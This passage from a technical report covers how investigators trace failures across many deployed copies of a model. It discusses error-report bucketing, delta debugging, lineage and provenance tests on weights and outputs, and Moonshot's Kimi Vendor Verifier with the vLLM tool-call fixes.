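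Scattering was the more common error in Microsoft's data. In a pre-release version of PowerPoint, scattering put up to 37% of reports in the wrong bucket. About 31% were in an extra bucket for a fault that already had one. Another 6% were alone in a bucket, which Glerum and colleagues assume was also a sorting error. Merging does less lasting harm because the rarer fault becomes visible once programmers fix the more common one.

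A developer who labels model failures has to make the same trade-off. If the label includes the hash of each site's adapter, reports of a fault in the shared parent are split across as many buckets as there are sites. If it includes only the parent's name and the type of complaint, a wrong unit at one hospital and a badly trained adapter at another go into the same bucket. The developer can use broad labels but store the whole manifest with each report, so that investigators can regroup the reports later. Microsoft did something similar with crashes of the Windows core. It kept the memory extracts for six months and sorted them again whenever it improved its rules.

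Changing the labels also causes a problem Microsoft calls "failure shift". New reports of a fault go into a different bucket, so the old fault seems to have disappeared and a new one to have begun. Upgrading the parent model could cause this across a whole fleet if the label includes the parent's version number.

### Searching a list of changes

Once an investigator has a copy that fails and a version that works, the cause is somewhere in the list of differences between them. If the changes were made in a known order, the investigator can find the cause quickly by bisection, which starts by testing the version halfway through the list. If that version fails, the cause is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. Each test halves the remaining list, so finding the cause among 1,000 changes takes about ten tests.

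Bisection suits a site's own history of retraining and edited instructions, as long as the site has kept the old adapters and settings and the failure persists in later versions once introduced. Random variation is a serious problem because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If a fault shows up on 30% of runs, a single run of a faulty version will look fine 70% of the time. Running each version ten times cuts the chance of missing the fault to about 3%.

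Two sites' manifests usually differ in ways that have no order. Delta debugging, which Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe, can search such a list. It applies some of the differences to the working version and checks whether the failure appears. A test can also be unresolved, for example if the program won't start. The algorithm works as follows:

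1. Split the differences into two groups and test each alone. If one group produces the failure, keep only that group and start again.
2. If neither does, test what remains after leaving out each group in turn. If the failure still appears, discard the group left out.
3. If nothing can go, split the differences into smaller groups and repeat.
4. Stop when leaving out any single difference makes the failure disappear.

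Suppose two copies have eight differences, and the failure needs both number 3 and number 6. Neither half of the list produces it alone. The algorithm moves to pairs and finds it can drop 1 and 2, then 7 and 8. It then drops 4 and 5 one at a time, which leaves 3 and 6. For ten differences, delta debugging needs at most 130 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Its guarantee is weaker than that of testing every combination, because leaving out several of the remaining differences together might still give a smaller set that fails.

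Unresolved tests can slow the search badly. Cleve and Zeller had a new version of a debugging program that failed because of one of 8,721 small changes to its code. Most subsets of the changes didn't produce a working program, so the search took 470 tests. Grouping the changes by file and function, which kept related changes together, reduced that to 97.

The same method can shorten the input that triggers a failure. Cleve and Zeller used 57 tests to cut a browser-crashing web page from 896 lines to one. An investigator could do the same with a long prompt, although each test would need repeated runs.

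### Fleet statistics for models on phones

Windows can detect a crash by itself, but a model that gives a wrong answer keeps running, and usually nobody reports the error to the developer. To work without such reports, *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023; final version by Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low confidence as a warning sign for image classifiers on mobile devices.

In the 2023 design, the device flags an image if the model gives its top answer a probability below 0.9. It sends the flag to a central log with the time, location, device and model version, and the server can add the weather. Nazar then searches the log for attributes that often occur with flags. It ranks them by risk ratio, which is the share of entries flagged among those with the attribute, divided by the share among those without it. Hao and colleagues give a small example:

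| Location | Weather | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | Yes (false alarm) |
| New York | Snow | Yes |
| Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

Both snowy entries are flagged, but only one of the three clear ones is, so snow has a risk ratio of 3. New York's ratio is 1.3. Nazar also finds combinations such as "snow in New York", but drops them when a broader cause ranks higher. It then marks the snowy entries as normal and tests New York again. Only one of the three New York entries is still flagged, below the required 51%, so Nazar drops New York, leaving snow as the only cause.

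Hao and colleagues tested this on animal photographs with artificial rain, snow and fog. In seven of eight scenarios, Nazar grouped the images exactly by their true causes. In another experiment, they gave the system the true causes and adapted a separate model to each of 16 kinds of image damage and to undamaged images. Average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 42.4% for one model adapted to everything and 38.7% with no adaptation. A wrong diagnosis would reduce accuracy, however. The model adapted to fog was right on 66.7% of foggy images but only 26.8% of undamaged ones.

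Nazar can't identify a cause that the log doesn't record. If one manufacturer's lenses distort the images and the log has no field for lenses, Nazar may attribute the fault to a phone model or a city instead. It also misses wrong answers given with high confidence. SHIFT, a related 2025 method by Singh and colleagues, avoids this weakness by using known outcomes, but it compares one place with another and does not monitor a whole fleet.

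### An example with 200 sites

Suppose 200 hospitals use copies of a model that flags urgent patients. Twenty report that their copy misses patients with dangerously high blood glucose, and the other 180 have checked and found no such problem. Each manifest has six fields, including the versions of the input mapping and the serving stack, and the hash of the adapter, which differs at every site. The unaffected copies use three versions of the mapping and two of the serving stack.

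The table compares three values from one failing copy's manifest with the rest of the fleet. The last column uses PeerPressure's formula, with the 180 healthy copies as the sample.

| Value | Failing copies with it | Healthy copies with it | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Risk ratio | PeerPressure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input mapping 4.2 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 67% | 1.2% | 58 | 0.48 |
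| Serving stack 7 | 16 of 20 | 120 of 180 | 12% | 6.3% | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| This site's adapter | 1 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 100% | 9.5% | 10 | 0.29 |

Mapping 4.2 is the value to investigate first because it is common among the failing copies and rare among the healthy ones. Most failing copies also use serving stack 7, but so do most healthy ones.

This doesn't yet prove that mapping 4.2 is the cause. The investigator should replay saved inputs from missed patients with an older mapping at a few of the 18 sites, then try mapping 4.2 on a healthy copy in a test environment. If the alerts return in the first test and disappear in the second, the mapping is the cause. The exceptions also need explaining. Version 4.2 may leave out the conversion from millimoles to milligrams, which wouldn't affect the nine healthy sites if they already record glucose in milligrams. The two failing sites with a different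 mapping may have another fault that produces the same complaint.

Counts can't separate causes that always occur together. If a single reseller set up all 27 sites with mapping 4.2, and no other sites, the reseller's other choices would show the same pattern as the mapping. Only swapping the parts would show which was the cause.

Comparing only a few failing copies can also produce false leads. With three failing copies, a value that half the fleet uses has about a one in eight chance of appearing in all three by luck. A manifest with 1,000 independent fields of that kind would produce more than 100 false leads.

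### Where the comparison with Windows breaks down

PeerPressure repairs a computer by giving it the majority's value, which makes sense when most computers should have the same setting. AI models are adapted locally because sites should differ. For example, Michigan's sepsis model would have missed more patients if it had used the higher alert thresholds that suited the other three health systems. An unusual value in a manifest is therefore a reason to ask why the site chose it, since the site may have had a good reason.

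The weights are a bigger obstacle, because separately trained adapters differ in almost every number, while most Registry entries have one common value. In the 200-site example, every site's adapter, even a healthy one, would get a suspicious-looking probability of about 0.29, because no two adapters match.

Comparing individual weights inside the adapter makes this worse. If a matrix has 16,777,216 weights and each weight has a different value at every site, PeerPressure's formula gives every weight the same probability, about one in 8.4 million, so they all tie for first place. Rounding the weights would create some matches, but a single weight has no separate function as a Registry entry does, because its effect depends on the weights around it.

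Two adapters can even behave identically while their stored numbers differ. LoRA adds the product BA to the parent's weights. For any invertible r × r matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA, so a site could store BR and R⁻¹A instead and get the same model. Comparing the two files would show differences nearly everywhere, none of which affect the model's behavior.

Delta debugging also has trouble here. An investigator could switch on a failing adapter in only some of the model's layers, but the layers were trained to work together. A half-adapted model may fail in a new way, which leaves the test unresolved, as happened when the debugging program wouldn't build with half its changes.

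Fleet statistics are more useful for facts about how each adapter was made. The parent version, training data source, learning rate and training software take far fewer values than the weights do, and a manifest can record them. If 18 of 20 failing adapters were trained on one shared dataset that few healthy sites used, the dataset becomes a suspect, like the input mapping. If the failing adapters share nothing like this, an investigator has to look at how training changed each copy's weights and internal activity as a whole.

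## Family trees of language models: identifying a copy from its weights or outputs

Before studying how training changed a copy, an investigator has to know which copy it is and which parent it came from. Good records show both. Without them, researchers can infer a model's ancestry from its weights or outputs. However, most of their methods test whether a model descends from a particular parent, while an investigator usually knows the parent and has to identify one copy among its many siblings.

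### What records prove

Three kinds of record can accompany a model file:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two parties hold exactly the same file | Who made the file, and from what |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved exactly this file | Whether the signer's description of the file is true |
| Bill of materials | What the maker declares went into the model | Whether the declaration is complete and honest |

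To sign a model, the publisher hashes its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, and anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures.

A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its parent, training datasets and software libraries. If each entry includes a hash, the bills link together. The bill for a hospital's model identifies the exact parent file, and the parent's bill identifies what came before it. A developer that finds a fault in one dataset can then search the bills for every affected copy.

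Hashes can't show that two different files are related, because a fine-tuned copy's hash is no more similar to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that written records depend on an honest distributor.

None of these records shows which file produced an answer. A hospital may store a correctly signed adapter while its server still runs last month's version. The server can hash the weights and adapter when it loads them and write both hashes into the log entry for every request. The investigator still has to trust whoever runs the server, unless outside tests can confirm which weights it uses. Confirming this from outside was a problem with Kimi K2.

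*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lacked information about their ancestry.

Companies may also omit the parent model from their public descriptions. In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor released Composer 2, which Sina's *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (2026) describes as Cursor's self-developed model. Outside developers soon identified it as a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and that the company behind Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Customers can't tell from the parent alone which version of Composer 2 answered a particular request or what Cursor's own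 training had changed.

### Testing descent through a model's answers

Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means that they can send prompts and read answers but can't see the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's output unchanged. The test has four steps:

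1. Choose random short prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several control models, which are unrelated models with similar abilities. Record the first token, or piece of text, that each one produces.
3. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the suspected parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
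4. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if it matches the parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

With 1,000 prompts, for example, a 45% match with the parent would be significantly higher than a 40% match with the closest control, but a 42% match would not. The significance threshold also depends on the number of controls, because each extra comparison increases the chance of a false result.

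Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters, without specifying a suspected parent. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true parent–child pairs. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also more false ones, because it began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models.

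Accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct results fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in another, which included specialised medical and coding models. An investigator who tests a medical model against general-purpose controls may conclude that it is related to another model when the two only share a subject.

The test also did well on 176 language models in *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

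This accuracy does little to tell siblings apart. If 200 hospitals have fine-tuned the same parent, a perfect test would show that all 200 copies descend from it. *Stemma* (2026), another black-box method, counts two models as related even if they run under different deployment configurations. That suits a developer who wants to enforce a licence, but the configuration may have caused the failure an investigator is trying to explain.

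Black-box tests can at least show whether a service has adapted the parent model. Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) developed one for image generators in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*. It estimates the number of independent ways in which a model's images vary and compares this with the result for the original model. In a small trial with five LoRA adaptations and five unrelated models, it separated the original from its adaptations perfectly (AUROC 1), but was less accurate at separating the whole family from unrelated models (AUROC 0.855). A developer could use such a test to show that a harmful image came from an adapted copy, but not which one.

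### Why similar answers can mislead

Two models can give similar answers because they learned from the same data, even if neither descends from the other. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models with documented histories. They gave each model 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens it rated most likely to come next, using a layer near the end of the model. The similarity score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the texts. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens score 10/30, or 0.33.

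Models that shared training data but no weights scored 0.48 on average, while fine-tuned models and their parents scored 0.39. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.22. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, and correcting for shared vocabulary reduced them to 0.35 and 0.33. Even so, a high score can't prove that one model descends from another, because models with no shared weights can also score high.

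The researchers then ranked 33 possible parents for each of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models further. The true parent ranked first once and second four times. In two cases, the instruction-tuned version of the true parent, a sibling of the DeepSeek model, ranked first.

Compression makes closely related models even harder to tell apart. When the researchers stored a model's weights with only 4 bits each, its similarity to the original fell to between 0.82 and 0.85. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81. A score of about 0.82 could come from a compressed copy of the same model or from a different but closely related model.

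The method normally reads a layer inside the model, but it also works with a service that returns a few likely tokens for each prompt. With only the top five tokens from the final output, it separated related from unrelated pairs of models with an AUROC of 0.87.

### Measuring relatedness in the weights

Investigators who have the weights can compare them directly. Horwitz and colleagues rebuild whole family trees by measuring the distance between the weights of each pair of models, because parents and children tend to be closest. For LoRA copies, they use the rank of the difference between the weights instead, since an adapter of rank r can change each matrix only by a matrix of rank r or less.

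Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, they use kurtosis, which is high when a set of numbers contains a few extreme values:

k = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the mean weight in its layer, E is an average over the layer, and the sum runs over the layers. In the experiments, kurtosis rose during broad initial training and fell during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned relative with lower kurtosis is probably the later of the two. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

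They tested this mainly on image models. In four collections of 105 models, the method got between 83% and 100% of the parent–child links right, and it did worst when LoRA and full fine-tuning were mixed. It also correctly placed three siblings that differed only in their random training seed, because each was closer to the parent than to the others. But on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, labeling version 1.4 as the child of its sibling, version 1.3.

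Kurtosis is less reliable for language models. When Li and colleagues applied it to parent–child pairs from 16 families, it correctly identified the parent 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Distance also fails if someone rearranges a model's weights without changing what the model does. They can do this to the parent's layers as well as to LoRA adapters, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary.

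Thakur and Khoury get round this by comparing products of matrices. Language models consist of blocks that calculate a correction and add it to their input. In the simplest kind, a matrix W_in feeds the internal units and W_out carries the result back. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P changes these to PW_in and W_outPᵀ, but their product stays the same:

(W_outPᵀ)(PW_in) = W_outW_in = M

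Independently trained models also have something in common here, since training gives M a component along the identity matrix I. The researchers subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)I

where tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal and d is its number of rows. They compare the remainders, R, block by block using the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average is the lineage score.

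In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its descendants, the chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tuned model, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. Small models trained only to imitate another model's outputs also scored close to zero, so the score reflects inherited weights and not similar behaviour.

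The score works only for models with the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which model came first. It also can't tell siblings apart if the investigator compares them only with their parent, since Vicuna and the chat version have nearly equal scores. An investigator who has the suspect file should compare it with every stored copy. A hash is enough if nobody has changed the file. If somebody has compressed it or trained it further, the stored copy with the closest weights is the most likely source.

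### Using a third model to find the parent

Li and colleagues found a better way to tell which of two related models is the parent. They use a third model, called a witness, from the same family.

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so each model is a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions. Any three points lie on a flat surface, however, so they can be drawn as a triangle. Put the parent at (0, 0), one child at (3, 0) and another at (0, 4). Fine-tuning has moved the two children in directions at right angles to each other. This is realistic, because separate changes to millions of weights seldom line up. Now stand at each corner and measure the cosine of the angle between the directions to the other two:

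| Corner | Directions to the other two models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 |
| First child | (−3, 0) and (−3, 4) | 0.6 |
| Second child | (0, −4) and (3, −4) | 0.8 |

The directions from a child model to its parent and to its sibling both include undoing the child's own training, so they point partly the same way. The parent has no such training to undo, so the model with the lower cosine between its directions to the other two is probably the parent. In the language models that Li and colleagues tested, this cosine averaged 0.023 for the parent and 0.553 for the child.

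The rule doesn't need an exact right angle. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the size of the tested child's change divided by the size of the witness's change. Then:

cosine at the parent = ρ

cosine at the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The parent has the lower cosine whenever ρ < λ/2. This is equivalent to the witness lying closer to the parent than to the child, because the larger of two angles in a triangle faces the longer side.

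The rule can fail for a lightly trained copy if the witness was trained much more heavily on similar data. Suppose the copy's change is a quarter the size of the witness's and ρ is 0.2. The cosine is then 0.20 at the parent and 0.05 at the child, so the rule wrongly identifies the child as the parent. Hospitals that fine-tune a model for the same task could produce such cases.

On the 176 models, the rule found the parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and in 99.4% when the researchers averaged over all available witnesses. They checked the results against model descriptions on Hugging Face, some of which could be wrong.

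The same measurements can show whether two copies are siblings. If three children have moved equally far from their parent, at right angles to one another, and one of them is the witness, the other two both score 0.5. A parent and child would score 0 and 0.71 with the same witness. Two high scores therefore suggest siblings, and one low score suggests a parent and child. The cut-off has to come from families whose history is known. With such cut-offs, Li and colleagues classified pairs in new families with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, which is the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of pair.

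This would be useful if two hospitals' copies had the same fault. If one hospital had built its copy from the other's, the fault could have come with it. If the copies are siblings, the parent or a shared dataset is a more likely source. But the investigator would need the weights of both copies and a witness, and the result wouldn't show which copy produced a particular answer.

### Telling siblings apart by their training data

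Sibling models differ mainly because of their training data, which affects the probabilities they assign to text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to rebuild family trees without access to the weights. The service must report the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) that the model assigns to text the investigator supplies.

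Fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the training examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep some of this rise. For each task, the researchers calculate how much higher the log-likelihood of that task's examples is under a model than under its candidate parent. If the candidate is the true parent, only the task used in the last round of training should show a large difference. The candidate's score is the largest rise minus either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger.

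Suppose a developer trained a model on maths and then on translation. With invented figures, the scores might look like this:

| Possible parent | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Model trained on maths (the true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sibling trained on maths, then summaries | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The original model scores lower because two tasks separate it from the final model, and the sibling scores lower because it has learned something the final model hasn't.

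The researchers tested this on 25 trees, each containing seven or nine language models, and specified the root model and the tasks used. The method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, but only 56% of the time with new examples of the same kind. Guessing would succeed 13 to 17% of the time. A method based on matching answers reached 62% and 51%, respectively.

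An investigator could adapt this to siblings by checking which site's training examples the unidentified copy rates as unusually probable, compared with the parent. The study did not test this with hundreds of siblings. Hospitals that train for the same task would differ mainly in their individual examples, and privacy rules may prevent an investigator from using those patient records.

If the investigator has every candidate copy, it is simpler to send the same prompts to all of them and see which one's answers match. If two siblings give the same first token on 98% of random prompts, a set of 150 prompts has about a 95% chance of including at least one on which they differ.

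Choosing the prompts carefully would reduce the number needed. For each prompt they used, Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 random candidates and kept the one on which their known models disagreed most. This cut the agreement between the two most similar models from 64% to 16%. With about 250 selected prompts, they found as many true parent–child pairs as with 1,000 random ones. Siblings fine-tuned from one parent would probably agree more often than the two models in that comparison, which were not siblings. The investigator would also have to run each prompt several times.

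### A separate mark for each customer

A developer could make identification easier by putting a different mark in each customer's copy. For example, it could train each copy to give its own combination of answers to a few secret prompts. Eight prompts with two possible answers each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to distinguish 200 hospitals. The developer would want some spare prompts in case later training changed an answer.

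The main difficulty is that customers fine-tune their copies after receiving them. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of marks in image classifiers that found none reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning (removing less important weights). A hospital could therefore erase its mark by accident. If the developer hosts the training, it can add the mark afterwards, but this changes the copy again, so somebody has to retest it.

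Another option is to mark the text each copy produces. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can remove or forge marks in AI-generated content by fairly simple means. A forged mark would lead investigators to the wrong customer.

Marks would be most useful for leaked weights or for a service that doesn't disclose which copy it runs. In an ordinary complaint, the customer usually knows which service gave the answer, and a log entry with the hash of the full manifest is more useful than a mark. The hash also covers the parts outside the weights, and logging it leaves the model unchanged.

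## Kimi K2: one set of weights served by many companies

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 with downloadable weights in 2025. Many companies run the model on their own machines and sell access to it through an endpoint. Their customers can't see the software or settings behind that endpoint.

All these hosts were nominally running the same weights, so their endpoints differed mainly because of how each host ran the model. Some hosts may also have compressed the weights to save memory. None had retrained the model for a site, so the case shows which faults an investigator should rule out before blaming local training.

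Many of the complaints Moonshot received were about tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message in which a language model names a tool, such as web search, and fills in its inputs. Other software then carries it out. One missing field can make the call fail, and in a long task a failed call can spoil the steps that follow.

### A fixed set of 4,000 requests

Moonshot AI responded with a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends the same 4,000 requests to every endpoint and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools that the model may use. Moonshot has published half of the requests, along with its own service's responses, so that anyone can repeat that part of the test. It also fixed the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, at 0.6 for K2 0905 (the September 2025 version)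 and 1.0 for K2 Thinking (which reasons at length before it answers).

The test has two measures. Trigger similarity shows whether an endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the endpoint does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot's service does. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

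F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the trigger similarity. The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that match the tool's schema, which lists the inputs the tool needs and their types.

For example, in one run on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, K2 0905 called a tool on 1,325 requests. Moonshot's service called one on 1,274, and both did on about 1,086. Precision was therefore 0.82, recall 0.85 and F1 0.84. Only 1,007 of the vLLM run's 1,325 calls were valid, a schema accuracy of 0.76.

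Because the model's output is partly random, even repeated runs of Moonshot's own service don't fully agree with each other. They reached an average F1 of only 0.84 on K2 0905 and 0.76 on K2 Thinking, so Moonshot set the pass marks at 0.80 and 0.73, respectively. The table gives some of Moonshot's results for K2 0905 on 15 November 2025.

| Endpoint | Trigger similarity (F1) | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
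|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

An endpoint can do well on one measure and badly on the other. All of Groq's calls were valid, but it made too many of them on the wrong requests. Together had the opposite problem. Nebius made so few calls that its F1 could not have exceeded 0.67 even if every call had matched. On K2 Thinking, the host Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's service called one on 1,958.

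A host's good result on one model is also weak evidence about its other models. In tests on the same day, DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 100% on K2 0905 but 87% on K2 Thinking. AtlasCloud's was 72% on K2 0905 and 96% on K2 Thinking.

### Tracing the failures on vLLM

vLLM had at first done far worse than the table shows. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running K2 0905 on vLLM and getting only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service in the results the engineer wanted to match. The requests and the model were the same, so the model could evidently do better and the software was the natural suspect.

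Only 30 tool calls were invalid, but 3,705 responses ended normally with no tool call. Most of the shortfall came from calls the model never attempted, so the engineer looked at the input the model was receiving.

vLLM normally uses the model's template to turn a conversation into one long prompt. The engineer did this step outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to a lower-level vLLM endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. Both routes used the same weights, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM filled in the template.

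The main cause was a missing option, which K2's template needs in order to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's code declares by name. K2's code accepted this one without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it and gave no error message. Moonshot added the declaration to the model's files, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard options through.

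A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier tool call had no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. K2's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list into the prompt as computer code. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both forms.

The third fault was in how vLLM parsed the model's output. K2 should label each tool call in a form such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied them, and vLLM's parser then failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service had avoided this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model, and Moonshot advised other hosts to do the same. Fixing the first two faults also made the wrong labels less common, because the model copied them more often when the prompt was malformed.

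| | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM before the repairs | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |

After the repairs, valid calls rose more than fourfold but schema accuracy fell, so anyone watching only schema accuracy would have thought the repairs had made things worse. The article's text gives 971 valid calls after the repairs, but its table and Moonshot's results both give 1,007.

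The engineer didn't publish a separate score for each repair. The experiment with the finished prompt avoided both of the first two faults, so it can't separate their effects either. But the engineer calls the missing option the primary source of the failures.

After the repairs, 318 calls were still invalid. The model sometimes called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not listed in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unlisted tool. vLLM had nothing similar. Moonshot's perfect score therefore reflects its software as well as the weights, so a host could run the weights correctly and still score lower.

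The missing component may also explain a cluster of scores in Moonshot's November results. SGLang, another open-source serving program, had a schema accuracy of 73%, and four companies scored between 72% and 73%. These companies may have been running one of the two programs without such a filter, although Moonshot's results do not list each company's software.

Moonshot made its repairs in small files that come with the weights. A host that downloaded K2 before the repairs would have the same weights hash as one that downloaded it afterwards, but a different template. A copy's manifest therefore needs a separate hash for the template.

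### Six checks for later Kimi models

Moonshot broadened the test in April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and that Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. It made its own service enforce the right ones, but other companies' endpoints still scored differently from it on a public benchmark. The new Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks:

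| Check | Faults it is designed to find | Score of Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings | Endpoints that accept wrong sampling settings | Must pass before the other checks |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image input, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Memory faults and lost precision that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
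| K2 tool-call test | Tool calls that are malformed or on the wrong requests | Compared by F1 and schema accuracy |
| SWE-Bench, programming tasks | Faults that affect a whole agent task | Not public |

EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version of the first check that covers five settings, including the temperature. For each setting, it sends a short request with the correct value, which the endpoint should accept, and another with a wrong value, which the endpoint should reject with an error. A time-out doesn't count as a rejection. The check needs only a few short requests, but it can't show whether the server applies a value after accepting it.

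All six checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models so they can find faults before customers do.

### The same problem with other models

In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It ran the 30 AIME 2025 questions 32 times on each endpoint. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

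CompactifAI sells compressed models, so its low score probably came from changed weights. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure scored low because it was running old vLLM code that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% by 20 August. Amazon's score fell from 83.3% to 80.0% over the same period, and Willison had found no explanation for its low score. OpenAI now includes a compatibility test with the model's code, and its *gpt-oss* page lists a guide to verifying that a host has set the model up correctly.

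Artificial Analysis has since turned the comparison into a regular index. It runs each model itself, following the developer's recommendations, and scores other endpoints as a percentage of its own result. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the weights, software version and launch settings for each reference copy, in effect a public manifest. This avoids the problem with Moonshot's service, whose additional software other hosts can't inspect.

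On 9 November 2026, 24 of 103 endpoints scored significantly below their reference, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026). With the 95% confidence intervals it used, chance alone would put about three there. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, it found two common causes:

- Some hosts of the model GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. The worst affected scored half the reference or less on hard science questions.
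- Hosts of gpt-oss-120b handled tool calls differently. Some scored 22% on a tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference.

The lowest-scoring endpoints also produced about half as many tokens as the reference. An investigator can check the length of saved answers in minutes, before running any benchmark.

The differences between hosts vary by model and over time. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts, from Google Vertex at 78% of the reference to Amazon at 104%. Amazon was at the bottom of the chart in August 2025, though on a different test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* shows a range of only 93% to 102% for Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model.

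Some customers don't know which host answered them. OpenRouter is a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reports that a request for DeepSeek V4 Flash can go to any of about 20 companies. On a tool-calling test in September 2026, DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 81% and DigitalOcean's scored 58%. Unless customers of such a service log the host's name with every answer, they can't match a complaint to an endpoint.

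### Testing whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers

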